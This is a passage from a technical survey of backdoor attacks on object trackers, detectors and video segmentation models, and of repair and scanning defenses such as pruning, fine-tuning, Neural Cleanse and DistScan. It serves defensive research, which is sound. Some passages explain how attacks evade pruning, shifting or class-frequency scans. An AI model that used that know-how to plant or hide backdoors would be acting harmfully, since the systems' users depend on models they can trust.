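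The ranking may also be wrong. In a layer whose outputs are never negative, such as one with a ReLU, a channel with a small activation is nearly inactive. If a layer also produces negative values, the channels with the lowest activations could be carrying strong negative signals. Removing randomly chosen channels for comparison would show whether the ranking identified unimportant channels at all.

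Under Liu and colleagues' stopping rule, a defender would have stopped pruning before removing 5 percent of the channels. The experiment therefore never reached the pruning levels at which backdoors disappeared from Liu and colleagues' networks. Fine-tuning the pruned tracker, which Li and colleagues did not do, might have restored some clean precision and allowed more pruning.

OSTrack is a transformer, so Huang and colleagues pruned its attention heads instead. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and each head computes its own weights for how strongly the patches influence one another. They scored the heads by importance and masked up to 132 of the least important ones. On LaSOT, the triggered score rose slightly as the clean score fell, but the triggered score never came close to normal. This doesn't quite test the spare-capacity theory, because a head can be active and still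 matter little to clean performance.

### Repair along a path between two models

Li and colleagues also tried mode connectivity repair, which Pu Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2020. Suppose a defender has two networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights. Averaging their weights usually gives a network that performs badly. It is often possible, however, to find a curved path from one set of weights to the other along which every network performs well on clean data. A common choice is the curve

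θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ_c + t²θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the fixed weights of the two original networks, both of which may have backdoors. The defender trains only θ_c, the control point that bends the curve, to keep the loss on a small clean dataset low along the whole path. The repaired model is the network at t = 0.5, whose weights are one quarter θ₁, one quarter θ₂ and one half θ_c. The defender hopes that the middle of the path, which depends heavily on clean training, keeps the ordinary behavior and loses the response to the trigger.

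For the second network, Li and colleagues trained another backdoored tracker from different starting weights. They trained the path for 100 epochs and took its midpoint. With 5 percent clean data, clean precision was 82.00 percent and triggered precision fell from 25.52 to 17.27 percent, a recovery share of −15 percent. With 10 percent clean data, clean precision was 84.11 percent and triggered precision fell to 22.05 percent, a recovery share of −6 percent. The method preserved clean performance far better than pruning did, but the trigger became slightly more harmful. Each setting has only one result, so the drop could be partly chance.

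Li and colleagues conjecture that repairing every frame isn't enough to influence the whole tracking process, because tracking is much more complicated than classification. A tracker's feedback loop makes this conceivable, but it can explain the failure only if the method did repair the individual frames. Their measure of feature separation could show whether it did. If the separation at the midpoint is small and the tracker still fails, the conjecture gains support. If the separation is still large, the method did not repair the frames, which would not be surprising because both ends of the path are trackers that FSBA had trained to keep triggered features apart from clean ones.

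### Repairs on object detectors

Object detectors have no feedback loop, so they provide a rough test of the feedback explanation. If feedback were the main obstacle, fine-tuning and pruning should work well on them.

Fine-tuning and pruning didn't work well against the attack in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022). In this poison-only attack, the adversary puts a small white patch on some of the objects in the training images and shrinks those objects' annotated boxes to nothing, so the detector learns to overlook anything with the patch. On COCO images with the patch on every object, a backdoored Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 10.6 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for a benign one.

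Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the detector on 10 percent of the clean test images at the original learning rate. Triggered mAP stayed below 15 percent, so the recovery share was less than 18 percent. When they pruned the neurons with the lowest activations, triggered mAP fell further.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, report much the same for a training-controlled attack. Its SPONGE version floods the output with false detections, and its BLINDING version makes the detector miss every object in the scene. A benign YOLOv5-s detector scores 32.6 percent mAP on triggered images; SPONGE lowers this to 2.1 percent and BLINDING to 8.5 percent. They fine-tuned a backdoored YOLOv5-s on 10 percent of the clean COCO test images, again at the original learning rate, and triggered mAP stayed under 13 percent. The recovery share is therefore below 36 percent if they repaired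 a SPONGE detector and below 19 percent if they repaired a BLINDING one. Pruning didn't restore triggered mAP at any rate they tried.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the clean images contain too few features resembling the trigger to correct the backdoor fully, and that pruning fails because clean and backdoor behavior share neurons. Liu and colleagues designed their pruning-aware attack to create shared neurons, and an attack that trains one network on both objectives at once might create them as a side effect. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues infer the overlap from the failure of pruning. A direct check would compare the activations of individual neurons on clean and triggered images, as Liu and colleagues did for faces.

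One older result is more favorable to repair. The traffic-sign network that Liu and colleagues repaired was also a Faster R-CNN, and its backdoor was untargeted, so a sticky note on a sign made the detector give the sign either of the two wrong labels. The repair lowered attack success, which they define as the fraction of accuracy that the trigger destroys, from 98 to 35 percent. Accuracy on signs with the note therefore rose from 2 to 65 percent of the accuracy on clean signs. If the note barely affects a benign detector, the recovery share is roughly 60 percent, more than any repair achieved on FSBA, BadTrack or the two later detector attacks.

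So pruning can work on a model that outputs boxes, even when the attack has no target label. It also worked despite heavy poisoning. The adversary had added a triggered copy of every training image, while Luo and colleagues' attack used a poisoning rate of 5 percent. The most obvious remaining difference is that the sticky note changes a label, much as in a classifier, while the white patch makes the object vanish. The traffic-sign detector also had only three classes, which may have left it with more spare capacity than a detector trained on the 80 classes of COCO.

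### Repairs on a video segmentation model

Zhang and colleagues, who developed BadVSFM, tried a wider set of defenses on SAM2. They fine-tuned the backdoored model for 10 epochs on clean data equal to 1, 5 or 10 percent of the original dataset. For pruning, they removed 5, 15 or 30 channels from the last convolutional layer. The table shows the main results on DAVIS. "Overlap" is the average overlap between the predicted and true masks on clean video. "Success" is the percentage of triggered frames for which the model returns an empty mask, and a working defense should lower it.

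| Defense | Clicks: overlap | Clicks: success | Boxes: overlap | Boxes: success | Masks: overlap | Masks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 93.0 | 0.852 | 92.2 | 0.895 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 1% | 0.655 | 97.4 | 0.860 | 90.8 | 0.891 | 49.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% | 0.784 | 97.8 | 0.804 | 98.4 | 0.885 | 44.1 |
| Pruning, 5 channels | 0.544 | 91.5 | 0.850 | 92.3 | 0.894 | 46.7 |
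| Pruning, 30 channels | 0.538 | 98.2 | 0.843 | 96.6 | 0.888 | 42.4 |
| PGBD | 0.544 | 91.5 | 0.847 | 91.9 | 0.895 | 45.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.820 | 97.9 | 0.866 | 88.8 | 0.890 | 53.2 |

No defense lowered the attack success rate by more than six points, and several raised it. These are the clearest failures of repair on any of the models, though some of the numbers are puzzling.

With click prompts, fine-tuning on 10 percent of the data raised the overlap on clean video from 0.556 to 0.784. A SAM2 model that Zhang and colleagues trained without a backdoor reached only 0.642, perhaps because it needed more training to handle clicks. A hospital that fine-tuned a downloaded model this way would see its results with clicks improve considerably while the backdoor remained intact.

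The failure of fine-tuning is also hard to reconcile with the conflicting gradients that Zhang and colleagues measured for clean and triggered frames. If the triggered gradients belong to the attack's own objective, a small training step that improves the model on clean frames should slightly weaken the attack. But after ten epochs of such steps, the attack's success rate with clicks and boxes was higher than before. The conflict may have mattered only while the backdoor was forming, or fine-tuning may have mainly changed the decoder, which this backdoor depends on much less.

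Unlike on SiamFC++, pruning left clean performance almost unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues had room to remove more channels. General damage to the model can also produce empty masks, and this might account for some of the increase to 98.2 percent with clicks. Counting the empty masks that the pruned model returns on clean video would show how much.

Prototype-guided backdoor defense (PGBD), a 2025 defense for classifiers, computes typical activations, called prototypes, for each class. It uses them to fine-tune the network so that a trigger is less able to move an image's activations toward the adversary's target. SAM2 has no classes, so Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the method. The adapted version had very little effect. Its results with clicks match those for pruning five channels to the last digit on all three published measures, which is either a coincidence or a copying error.

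Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned examples in the training data instead of repairing the weights. For each class, the defender collects the features of all training examples, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned examples tend to lie far from the mean in this direction because they share the trigger. The defender discards the most extreme examples and retrains. A victim of BadVSFM doesn't have the training data, so Zhang and colleagues tested the defense under more favorable conditions than a victim would have.

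BadVSFM trains the encoder to map all triggered frames to nearly the same point, which should make them stand out. But without classes, the defender has to compare frames from unrelated scenes, and the differences between scenes could hide the trigger. Finding only some of the poisoned frames wouldn't help much either. In a separate experiment, BadVSFM reached a success rate of 91.5 percent with clicks when only 2 percent of the frames were poisoned, which is about the share that would remain if a defender removed three fifths of the poisoned frames in the main setting.

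The 97.9 percent success rate after this defense is too high for ordinary retraining of the public SAM2 model. Ordinary training on the poisoned frames amounts to BadNet, which had almost no effect on SAM2. If Zhang and colleagues had removed the suspicious frames and retrained the public model that way, the backdoor should have almost disappeared, even if the search had found nothing. They must have continued from the backdoored weights or repeated the adversary's training procedure. If they continued from the backdoored weights, the result is closer to another fine-tuning experiment than to a test of Spectral Signatures. Starting from those weights would also fit the similar jump in clean overlap with clicks.

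### Is it the task or the attack?

The claim that repairs transfer poorly to trackers rests on experiments by researchers who were presenting attacks. They had good reason to show that their attacks survive the standard defenses, and little reason to spend weeks tuning those defenses. Most tested one model with one learning rate or schedule, and none repaired a backdoored classifier for comparison. Their results show how well repair works on a first attempt with ordinary settings, and more tuning might make it work better.

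Strong attacks also survive these repairs on classifiers. Liu and colleagues had to combine pruning with fine-tuning because an adversary who controls training could defeat pruning used alone. In FSBA, Detector Collapse and BadVSFM, the adversary also controls training, and FSBA and BadVSFM shape the features directly. Cheng trained one version of TAT to evade pruning. The best recovery on a tracker, 48 percent, came against BadTrack, which only poisons data. This suggests that the strength of the attack affects how well these repairs work.

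Luo and colleagues' attack is the main evidence that the task affects how well these repairs work. The attack simply poisons 5 percent of the training data, yet fine-tuning recovered less than 18 percent of the loss. Something about detection, or about making objects vanish, seems to make even a simple backdoor hard to remove. The collapse of SiamFC++ after losing the least active 5 percent of its channels is another sign that the task matters, provided the channels were ranked correctly.

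Part of the contrast with classifiers comes from the metrics. If a repair damages a ten-label classifier so badly that it guesses at random, the classifier outputs the adversary's label only about 10 percent of the time, so the attack success rate looks low. Triggered precision on a tracker rises only if the tracker follows the object. The same damaging repair can therefore look like a success on a classifier and a failure on a tracker. Liu and colleagues limited the loss of clean accuracy, so this difference doesn't account for their results, but their attack success rates still can't be compared directly with recovery shares.

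A matched comparison would change only the task. Li and colleagues' SiamRPN++ uses a ResNet-50 backbone, which is also a standard classifier. Researchers could backdoor both models with FSBA's objective, which only needs features, and then with a simple poison-only attack. They would give the defender the same share of clean data for both models and try a range of learning rates and pruning levels. They would choose among these settings by clean performance alone, since a real defender has no triggered videos. Recovery shares from several training runs would show whether the tracker is harder to repair. Applying the same repairs to benign models would show how much harm the repairs alone do.

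The repaired tracker would need one additional run, with every search region centered on the object's true position. If it tracks well in that run but badly in normal use, the feedback loop is defeating the repair. If it tracks badly in both, the backdoor is still active in the features.

The most obvious repair to add is fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found the combination most effective, but the experiments on all five attacks applied the two separately. Victims of a poison-only attack run the training themselves, so they could also try defenses that train a clean model on poisoned data. Li and colleagues set these defenses aside because FSBA's adversary controls the training. That objection doesn't apply to BadTrack, a poison-only attack, but Huang and colleagues tested only image preprocessing, fine-tuning and pruning.

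None of the five papers tests a repair designed specifically for trackers or detectors. Huang and colleagues do suggest letting the tracker keep learning while it runs. Their evidence is that DiMP with the BadTrack backdoor still reached an AUC of 49.56 percent on triggered LaSOT videos, compared with 54.67 percent for a benign DiMP. Continuous learning might be overwriting the response to the trigger, as fine-tuning is supposed to do. But DiMP doesn't divide its training frames into a small template and a larger search region, and BadTrack relies on that division to place its trigger, so DiMP may never have learned the backdoor.

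## Trigger inversion and model scanning

Fine-tuning and pruning alter a model whether or not it has a backdoor. A scanner checks for a backdoor before deployment, without knowledge of the trigger. The best-known scanners for classifiers use trigger inversion. They need the classifier's list of labels to define the search and to decide whether the result is suspicious, and a tracker has no such list.

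### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) turned trigger inversion into a practical test for classifiers. A backdoor gives the classifier a shortcut to one label, so a small patch can make it assign that label to almost any image, while an ordinary label requires a much larger change. The defender searches for the smallest effective patch for each label and checks whether one is abnormally small.

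A candidate trigger consists of a pattern t, which holds a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and values in between blend the two. A clean image x becomes (1 − m)·x + m·t. For each possible target label y, the defender solves

minimize over m and t: L(M((1 − m)·x + m·t), y) + σ·Σm

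M is the classifier, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when M confidently returns y. Σm is the total size of the mask, and σ sets the weight given to that size. The defender uses the same m and t on a set of clean images, so the patch can't exploit the peculiarities of one image. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) explains that σ starts small, which lets the search find a pattern that works, and then rises gradually to shrink the mask.

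This produces one mask size for each label. The outlier rule compares the sizes using the median, because a single tiny mask hardly moves it. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the sizes and their median. If s_y is the mask size for label y, its anomaly index is

a_y = |s_y − median(s)| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to one standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. For one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, the median size was 64.47 and the denominator was 13.24. The rule flagged only label 33, whose mask size of 16.12 gave an index of (64.47 − 16.12) ÷ 13.24, or 3.65.

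A cut-off of 2 is more likely to flag a benign classifier when there are many labels. If the classifier's mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, each label would have a 2.3 percent chance of falling that far below the median. The chance of at least one doing so would be 21 percent with 10 labels, 63 percent with 43 and 84 percent with 80. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, but a defender with many labels would do well to set the cut-off by scanning models known to be benign.

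Neural Cleanse also assumes a particular kind of trigger. Cheng, Tao and colleagues tested it on five kinds, each with 20 backdoored and 20 benign classifiers, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. Its accuracy was 0.88 for a patch that worked on images of every class, but 0.53 for a patch that worked on only one victim class, 0.55 and 0.45 for two photo filters, and 0.65 for WaNet, which warps the image very slightly. ABS, a later method that looks for neurons compromised by the backdoor as well as inverting triggers, reached 0.83 on the class-specific patches because it searches every pair of labels separately.

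Cheng, Tao and colleagues got better results by building scanners from examples of an attack. Their method takes 10 inputs that contain triggers, separates each into a clean image and a trigger, and uses the triggers to design a search for similar backdoors in other models. These scanners reached at least 0.88 on all five kinds. A buyer who has never seen a triggered video can't use this approach, although a company that has already suffered an attack could.

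### How the search grows, and what it finds without labels

A defender scanning a classifier with C classes must run C searches if the trigger works on every class. If the trigger works on only one victim class, the defender must search all C(C − 1) pairs of victim and target. For an 80-class detector, that is 80 × 79, or 6,320 pairs. If one search took a minute, 80 searches would take an hour and 20 minutes, and 6,320 would take more than four days. Checking for attacks that make objects of one class vanish adds another 80 searches.

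Trigger position and size multiply the number of searches again. In a classifier, the mask covers the whole image, and the optimization finds the position. An image for a detector may contain ten people, and the trigger might have to appear on each of them, at a fixed corner of each box, or anywhere in the scene. A defender who tried four placements and three sizes for every pair would need 75,840 searches.

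A single search for any small patch that makes a tracker fail could replace the search by class, but it can also find such patches in benign models. Ordinary networks have weaknesses that nobody planted, and gradient-based optimizers are good at finding them. Cheng, Tao and colleagues note that some normally trained models even contain natural equivalents of a backdoor. They also explain that Neural Cleanse fails on WaNet because the pattern it recovers is so large that it resembles a natural feature of the target class. Pasting a cat onto any picture is likely to make a classifier output "cat", whether or not the classifier has a backdoor.

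Neural Cleanse works on classifiers despite this problem because every label can be produced by some patch. The patches for the uninfected labels provide a baseline for how large an ordinary adversarial patch has to be on that model. A search for a patch that causes any failure returns only one patch, so there are no others to compare its size with. The objective is also easier to satisfy, because every kind of error counts.

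*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial remedy. It reports that plain inversion can produce general image transformations unrelated to the backdoor, so it constrains the search using the network's internal activations. The trigger must act through a limited part of these activations, 10 percent by default. The defender then combines this part with the remaining activations from a different image and checks whether the model still returns the target label. If it does, the trigger overrides the image's content, as a backdoor should. Other constraints keep the mask small and the altered image visually close to the original.

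Across eight attacks and nine models, the triggers UNICORN recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.6 percent. The attacks included filters and warping, which Neural Cleanse can't represent. UNICORN can because it also searches for the kind of image transformation the attack uses. It still searches label by label, but testing whether a patch overrides content doesn't inherently require many labels.

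### Adapting inversion to object detectors

A trigger affects some of a detector's candidate boxes more than others. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) observes that existing inversion methods assume the effect is equal across boxes. If the real trigger easily changes nearby boxes but barely changes the others, averaging the objective over all boxes directs much of the optimization toward changing those other boxes, and the search can drift away from the real trigger.

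Django reweights the boxes during the search, using a Gaussian function to give more influence to those most vulnerable to the current candidate trigger. Before the search, a label-proposal step narrows the classes to examine, so the defender doesn't have to run a full optimization for every pair. Shen and colleagues evaluated Django on 168 models, covering three datasets, three detector architectures and two types of attack. It outperformed six other methods, raising accuracy by up to 38 percent and cutting overhead by a factor of ten.

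The test models came from TrojAI, a multi-year scanning competition organized by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In a typical round, entrants have to distinguish several hundred benign models from a similar number of backdoored ones. The 168 models are from the training sets of rounds 10 and 13, which covered object detectors. The competition's target is a cross-entropy loss below 0.348, which usually corresponds to an accuracy of about 91 percent. An entrant who gave every model a 50 percent chance of having a backdoor would score 0.693, about twice the target.

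TrojAI entrants get more information about possible triggers than a buyer of a model would. Cheng, Tao and colleagues point out that in the first nine rounds, the organizers announced the types, size range and possible positions of triggers beforehand. Entrants could prepare a search for each announced type and flag a model if any search succeeded. If the object-detector rounds followed the same practice, their results measure how well a scanner finds an expected kind of backdoor and probably overstate how well it finds an unexpected one.

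ODSCAN (2024) reduces the number of searches by making stronger assumptions about the attack. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, whose own scanner competes with it, describe the procedure:

1. ODSCAN assumes that the trigger acts locally and turns one particular victim class into one particular target class. It uses these assumptions to discard most pairs and positions.
2. For the remaining candidates, it places a polygon of a single color on the image and adjusts the color by gradient descent.
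3. It uses the detector's confidence scores to help separate real triggers from other patterns, and flags the model if it recovers a working trigger.

These shortcuts make the search feasible, but a chessboard patch already violates the assumption of a single color. Natural objects are a harder case. Detector Collapse trained one backdoor on many varied images of a basketball and then activated it with a real ball. Averaged over camera angles, the attack worked in 76 percent of frames, compared with 52 percent for a fixed chessboard trigger. No single combination of mask and pattern describes a basketball from every side, so a search for a fixed patch may miss the triggers that work best in video.

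*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Liang, 2024) presents MIA, a method that detects backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. MIA is designed for two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, in which a region-proposal network marks areas that probably contain an object and a classification head then identifies what each area contains. If the backdoor is mostly in one of these modules, their outputs should be inconsistent. MIA gives each proposed area an inconsistency score, averages the scores, and flags the detector if the average exceeds a threshold. It doesn't apply to one-stage detectors such as YOLOv5, which have no separate proposal stage.

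### Comparing class frequencies with DistScan

DistScan is the class-counting method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, and it requires no access to the weights. The defender needs some clean images, the number of training objects in each class, and the detector's predictions before non-maximum suppression (NMS). The scan has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the clean images and collect every prediction made before NMS.
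2. Discard predictions with a confidence below 0.0005 and count the rest by class.
3. Divide the counts by their total, which gives a distribution B over the classes. Do the same with the training counts, which gives R.
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between B and R, and flag the detector if it exceeds a threshold.

With A = (B + R)/2 as the average of the two distributions, the divergence is

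JS(B, R) = ½ Σ B·ln(B/A) + ½ Σ R·ln(R/A)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693, when they have no class in common. Suppose 60 percent of the training objects are people, 30 percent are cars and 10 percent are dogs. A detector whose predictions split 58/31/11 has a divergence of about 0.0002, while one whose predictions split 40/30/30 has a divergence of 0.036, roughly 150 times as much. The second detector could still be quite accurate after NMS, since most of the predictions counted here never reach the final output.

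Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors trained on PASCAL VOC or MS-COCO. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained 18 benign models and 18 backdoored models for each of three attacks. All three attacks affect the whole scene. SPONGE, which causes false detections, and BLINDING, which makes objects vanish, are the two versions of Detector Collapse. The global misclassification attack (GMA) relabels every object as one target class.

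The table shows accuracy in percent; guessing would give 50. MIA has no results on YOLOv5. The last column gives MIA's AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher inconsistency score than a random benign one.

| Attack | Dataset | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | MIA, Faster R-CNN | MIA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | VOC | 100.00 | 97.22 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
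| SPONGE | COCO | 100.00 | 91.67 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| BLINDING | VOC | 100.00 | 100.00 | 88.89 | 0.79 |
| BLINDING | COCO | 97.22 | 94.44 | 77.78 | 0.60 |
| GMA | VOC | 100.00 | 91.67 | 86.11 | 0.91 |
| GMA | COCO | 91.67 | 100.00 | 58.33 | 0.40 |

DistScan's average over all 12 settings is 96.99 percent. ODSCAN scored 50 percent in every setting because it never recovered a working trigger and so classified every model as benign. Raising the number of optimization steps from 30 to 100 didn't help. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that DistScan leads the best applicable baseline by 27.32 points. That figure matches the gap on Faster R-CNN, where DistScan averages 95.83 percent and MIA averages 68.52 percent. On YOLOv5, where ODSCAN is the only baseline, the gap is 48 points.

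MIA's AUROC on SPONGE was 0.00, which means that essentially every backdoored model had a lower inconsistency score than every benign one. The score separated the two groups almost perfectly, but MIA treats high scores as the sign of a backdoor. The unusually low scores fit the way Detector Collapse corrupts both branches together.

The BLINDING results show the same pattern. On VOC, MIA caught 14 of the 18 backdoored models without a false alarm. Its AUROC was only 0.79, so the four it missed must have scored lower than more than 90 percent of the benign models. A defender who flagged unusually low scores as well as high ones would probably have caught all the SPONGE models and most of the BLINDING models. The defender would need benign models to set both thresholds, and the adversary could respond by aiming for an ordinary score.

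DistScan's reported accuracy of 96.99 percent is somewhat optimistic, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose the detection threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test models, which a real defender can't do. They chose the baselines' thresholds the same way, so the comparison is fair. They also tried setting the threshold from benign models alone, as a defender would. DistScan's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.

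The results for Faster R-CNN also depend on the choice of input images and confidence cut-off, which a defender would have to get right. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used crops that each contained a single object, with ten objects per class. When they used randomly chosen whole images instead, average accuracy on VOC fell from 96.30 to 67.59 percent. On COCO, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.0010 lowered average accuracy from 95.37 to 67.59 percent. YOLOv5 was much less sensitive.

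A detector that only recognized the objects in these crops would predict every class about equally often, even though the classes were unevenly represented in its training data. The similarity to the training data must therefore come largely from the thousands of very weak guesses in which the detector falls back on what was common in training. A slightly higher cut-off removes these guesses, which would explain why it does so much harm.

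The test models also had unusually strong backdoors. Wang, Zhao and colleagues kept only models whose mAP, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, was above 60 percent on clean images and below 5 percent on triggered ones. The detectors in the original BLINDING experiments would not have qualified, because their triggered mAP at that threshold was between 14 and 28 percent on the same two datasets. A weaker backdoor may shift the class frequencies less.

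A further test on VOC added 360 models, two more architectures and three local attacks that invent, relabel or remove objects. DistScan's mean AUROC fell to 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. ODSCAN's low score is surprising because it was designed for local attacks. If it scored 0.5 in the test settings with scene-wide attacks, which make up about a third of the total, its average on the local ones would still be only 0.62. Textured triggers could be the reason, or the published settings may not suit these models.

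In a training-controlled attack, the party that supplies the detector may also supply the class counts, and an adversary could adjust those counts to fit the backdoored model. The adversary could also add a term to the training objective that keeps the frequencies close to R. Public datasets such as COCO solve the problem of false counts, provided the detector really was trained on them. A commercial service normally returns only the boxes that remain after NMS, which is a more basic difficulty for its customers.

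### What a scanner could use in a tracker

In tracking by detection, a defender can scan the detector before connecting it to the component that links boxes into tracks. The detector has classes and candidate boxes, so the methods above apply without changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead test each input to a detector as it arrives, so the defender cannot learn whether the model has a backdoor until someone uses the backdoor.

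A category-agnostic tracker gives a scanner much less information. It has no class frequencies and outputs little besides box positions and sizes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues considered such spatial attributes but rejected them, because training data provide a natural reference for how often each class should appear but not for where boxes should lie or how large they should be.

MIA's comparison between modules has a closer counterpart in SiamFC++, which has three separate branches. Li and colleagues measured the same contrast in the centerness branch as in box regression. The trigger of their label-flipping attack, BOBA, raised the centerness loss by only 0.004, compared with 0.007 in a benign tracker, while FSBA's trigger raised it by 0.08. Disagreement between branches might therefore expose a backdoor like BOBA's, but FSBA disturbs all three branches at once, much as Detector Collapse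 does in a detector.

Measuring these differences requires both triggered and clean frames, but a defender scanning a model has only clean ones. FSBA hardly changes the clean precision of SiamFC++, so the backdoored tracker's branches may agree with each other on clean video as well as a benign tracker's do. The DistScan experiments show that a backdoor can leave traces in a detector's behavior on clean inputs. Researchers could look for similar traces in trackers by recording the scores of the three branches on the same clean videos for a group of benign and backdoored trackers.

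Li and colleagues did not test detection-based defenses, such as trigger inversion, on FSBA. They cite three such methods for classifiers but exclude them because detection can't directly make a model more robust, and they leave the question to future work. For someone deciding whether to download a tracker, a reliable warning would be nearly as good as a repair, since they could use another tracker.

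An inversion method for trackers would need a different objective. Let z be the template, x the search region and b the true box. Let P(·) paste the candidate trigger onto the object and scale it with the object's size. The defender could then solve

minimize over m and t: average of IoU(f(P(z), P(x)), b) + σ·Σm

where f is the tracker's box for a single frame and the average runs over many pairs of clean crops. The search looks for a small patch that makes the predicted boxes miss the objects. Because attacks differ in which input has to contain the trigger, the defender should run three searches, pasting it into z, into x or into both.

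The objective has to discount ordinary occlusion, or the search will favor patches that make an object hard to follow just by covering it. For every candidate, the defender can paste a plain gray patch with the same mask and count only the loss of overlap beyond what the gray patch causes. Size alone may not distinguish a trigger from an occluding patch. FSBA's trigger covers 1 percent of the search area, but for an object of 60 by 40 pixels, that is a square about 20 pixels on a side, or a sixth of the object's area. An optimized patch of that size might well defeat a benign tracker too.

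A single-frame objective can also miss a backdoor whose small errors add up from frame to frame. To catch such a backdoor, the defender could run the tracker for perhaps ten frames and measure the overlap at the end. This objective is harder to optimize because the tracker picks the highest-scoring position in each frame, and gradients don't pass through that choice. During the search, the defender would have to replace the choice with an average of all positions, weighted by their scores.

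For FSBA in particular, the features may offer an easier target. The attack maximizes

‖g(x) − g(P(x))‖₁ + ‖g(z) − g(P(z))‖₁

where g is the backbone and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The adversary changes the weights of g to increase this quantity, and a defender could hold the weights fixed and search for the patch that increases it most. The gap to detect is large, at least for the true trigger. On SiamFC, Li and colleagues measured a separation of 0.39 for a benign tracker and 8.46 for a backdoored one. The benign figure is for an arbitrary square, though, and an optimized patch would move a benign tracker's features further, by an amount these measurements don't reveal.

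UNICORN's test could help here. Li and colleagues found that the features of FSBA's triggered frames cluster together in all three trackers they studied, even though the frames show different objects. A defender could check whether a recovered patch also makes the features of unrelated crops cluster. An ordinary adversarial patch may shift each crop's features in a different direction, but some universal patches might also make them cluster, so the defender would need to try the check on benign trackers. Whether it would work on BadTrack depends on whether that backdoor also lies in the backbone's features.

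Neural Cleanse uses the other labels as its benign reference, and any of these searches needs a substitute. If the adversary wants a particular error, a defender could search the same tracker separately for patches that enlarge the box, shrink it, or push it left, right, up or down, and compare the results. The attack of Gu and colleagues, which controls the box's size and path, might make one of these errors unusually easy to induce. However, six outcomes are few for an outlier rule, and some errors may be easier to induce than others even in a benign tracker. The comparison is unlikely to help against an untargeted backdoor.

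The more general solution is to compare the suspect with a set of benign trackers that have the same architecture. The defender runs the same search on all of them, including the suspect, and flags the suspect if its effective patch is the smallest. A benign suspect trained in a comparable way is equally likely to take any rank, so with n reference trackers the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). That is 5 percent with 19 reference trackers and 1 percent with 99.

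*Cassandra* (2020) extends this idea for classifiers. Its hypothesis is that a universal perturbation needs less energy to fool a backdoored model than a clean one, and it trains a neural network on many models of both kinds to recognize the difference. A tracker version would need a large collection of both backdoored and benign trackers, and might recognize only attacks that resemble those in the collection.

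The compute needed to train such a reference limits who could use it. Li and colleagues trained each SiamFC++ for 20 epochs on four data-center GPUs. A defender who trained 19 benign copies could use any of them and would have no reason to download the suspect tracker. Training them makes sense for a platform that distributes models and receives many trackers with the same design, because it could reuse the reference trackers for every scan.

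Before anyone builds this, researchers could run a much smaller experiment on an FSBA tracker whose trigger they know. They would start the search at the true trigger, let the optimizer shrink it as far as possible, and compare the result with the smallest effective patches found on a few benign trackers. If the shrunken trigger is no smaller than those patches, they can't detect the backdoor by mask size, however good the search is. If it is clearly smaller, they could restart the search from random patterns and see how often the optimizer finds the trigger.

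## Perturbing the input to disable or detect a trigger

A customer of a commercial tracking service can't fine-tune, prune or scan the model, but can alter the video before uploading it. The customer might transform every frame to try to disable a trigger, or perturb one frame several times and compare the outputs to detect one. Researchers have tried transformations on trackers, with poor results. The detection methods were developed for classifiers and object detectors and depend on outputs that a tracker doesn't produce.

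### Flips, shifts and crops

A flipped photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so a classifier's label shouldn't change, but flipping changes the trigger's appearance and position. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which slightly changing a trigger's appearance could sharply weaken an attack.

The trigger's position can matter just as much. In an experiment in *DETOUR*, a detection transformer learned a backdoor from images with the trigger in the top-left corner. When the trigger was placed at 144 positions across the whole image, the average attack success rate was only about 4 percent. Shifting the frame would disable such a simple backdoor. The main attack in *DETOUR* avoids this weakness by training with triggers at several sizes, positions and viewing angles.

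Li and colleagues rule out transformations that move the object, because a tracker has to report where the object is. This rule is stricter than necessary. If a defender mirrors an entire video of width W, including the first frame and its box, a predicted center at x corresponds to W − x in the original, and converting it back loses no accuracy.

The bigger problem is that the network receives only rescaled crops, so shifting or resizing the video barely changes its input. If the whole video moves 50 pixels to the right, the crop moves with it, and if the video is twice as large, rescaling undoes the change. A trigger in the middle of the object stays in the middle of the crop. Trimming the edges of the frame removes only background outside the search region, until the trimming reaches places where the object might go.

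Flips and rotations do reach the network, but both have limits. A horizontal flip doesn't change a chessboard pattern with an odd number of columns. Rotation makes the size of the box less accurate. After a 15-degree turn, a rectangular object of 60 by 40 pixels needs a box of about 68 by 54, which has 54 percent more area. BadTrack also already tolerates some movement of the trigger, because its stealthier version places the trigger in the background beside the object during training and on the object's center during testing.

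### Color jitter and noise

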